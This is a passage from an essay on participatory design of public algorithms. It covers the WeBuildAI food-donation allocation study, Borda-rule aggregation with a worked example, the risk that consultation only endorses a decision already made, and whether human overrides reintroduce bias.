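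Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods may get less. The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received a donation, and a program used their answers to model each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever model represented them better.

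For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are *m* options, the one in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks three food pantries A, B, C; a recipient's ranks them C, B, A; and a dispatcher's ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and C gets 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. B comes first, although only one model ranked it first. Staff see each option's points and its average rank within each group, then make the final choice.

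Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs and thought the combined algorithm was fair. In a test on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation, so it does not show an effect on anyone's actual meals.

The process was also demanding. It took a year and involved a workshop and four or five individual sessions per person, for which participants received $10 an hour. Of the 23 participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions, including only two of the six donors. Almost all the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the charity's operations. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them,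 but Lee and colleagues planned to include the people themselves later.

In a chain, influence over one step may also have little effect on the outcome if someone else controls the next. Suppose home-care recipients use this method to give everyone who lives alone five more points, and Irene's score rises from 57 to 62. If officials then raise the threshold from 60 to 65, she stays in level 3. Participants also need a say over the thresholds, or at least to be told when someone changes them.

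### Consultation that approves a settled choice

WeBuildAI's participants influenced how the algorithm would allocate food, but the charity already wanted to use one. In a benefits office, the same arrangement could let officials say the community had approved a decision to automate, when people had only discussed the points.

Lee, Brubaker and colleagues say in *The Changing Contours of "Participation" in Data-driven, Algorithmic Ecosystems* (2018) that participants must be able to have "meaningful influence" over the direction of a system's development, and that communities may disagree about whether automation is suitable at all. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects vary widely and lack shared principles. An outsider can therefore learn little from the word "participatory" about how much power participants had.

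Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) write in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that the governance of new technologies is often top-down and reactive, which leaves marginalised communities with little power to address harms before they occur. They look for alternatives in Detroit's food sovereignty movement.

An agency could answer much of this criticism by consulting people before it signs a contract, offering "no system" as an option, and publishing which proposals it accepted and why it rejected the rest. The fact that voters elected a government, not a panel of volunteers, is a good reason to leave the final decision with elected politicians, but it doesn't justify consulting people only after the decision is made.

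### Does discretion bring back bias?

The strongest objection to these remedies is that officials who can change results will do so inconsistently, and in favour of people they find sympathetic. 412 Food Rescue offers evidence for this, since its human dispatchers sent 70% of the donations to 20% of the recipient organisations, often because those choices were convenient. This didn't require prejudice, only busy dispatchers calling the places that usually said yes. A more troubling example is Kentucky, where Black defendants faced harsher overrides. The EDPS quotes scholars who warn that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human bias undermining the consistency of the algorithm.

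But people don't always add bias, as the narrower racial gap in Allegheny County's staff decisions suggests. A uniform rule can also treat people unequally if it ignores a relevant difference, as the 80% residence test would for someone who works abroad.

The objection also applies to only some of the remedies. When an official removes the son from Viktor's record and runs the program again, Viktor gets what the formula gives anyone with the same facts. Step records, published rules, central correction and pauses don't require an official to decide who deserves more, either. Overrides and the Kafka button do require that judgment, but an agency can limit the risk by requiring evidence of a specific circumstance that the formula omits, having a second official read large changes, and comparing outcomes for similar applicants from different groups.

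These checks would not reveal the people who never asked. If only confident applicants press the Kafka button, they will get most of the exceptions, however fairly officials treat each request. Widlak and colleagues point out that agencies already use predictions to look for fraud and could use them to find cases that need human judgment. An official might then phone Irene about her buttons even if she had no daughter to complain for her.
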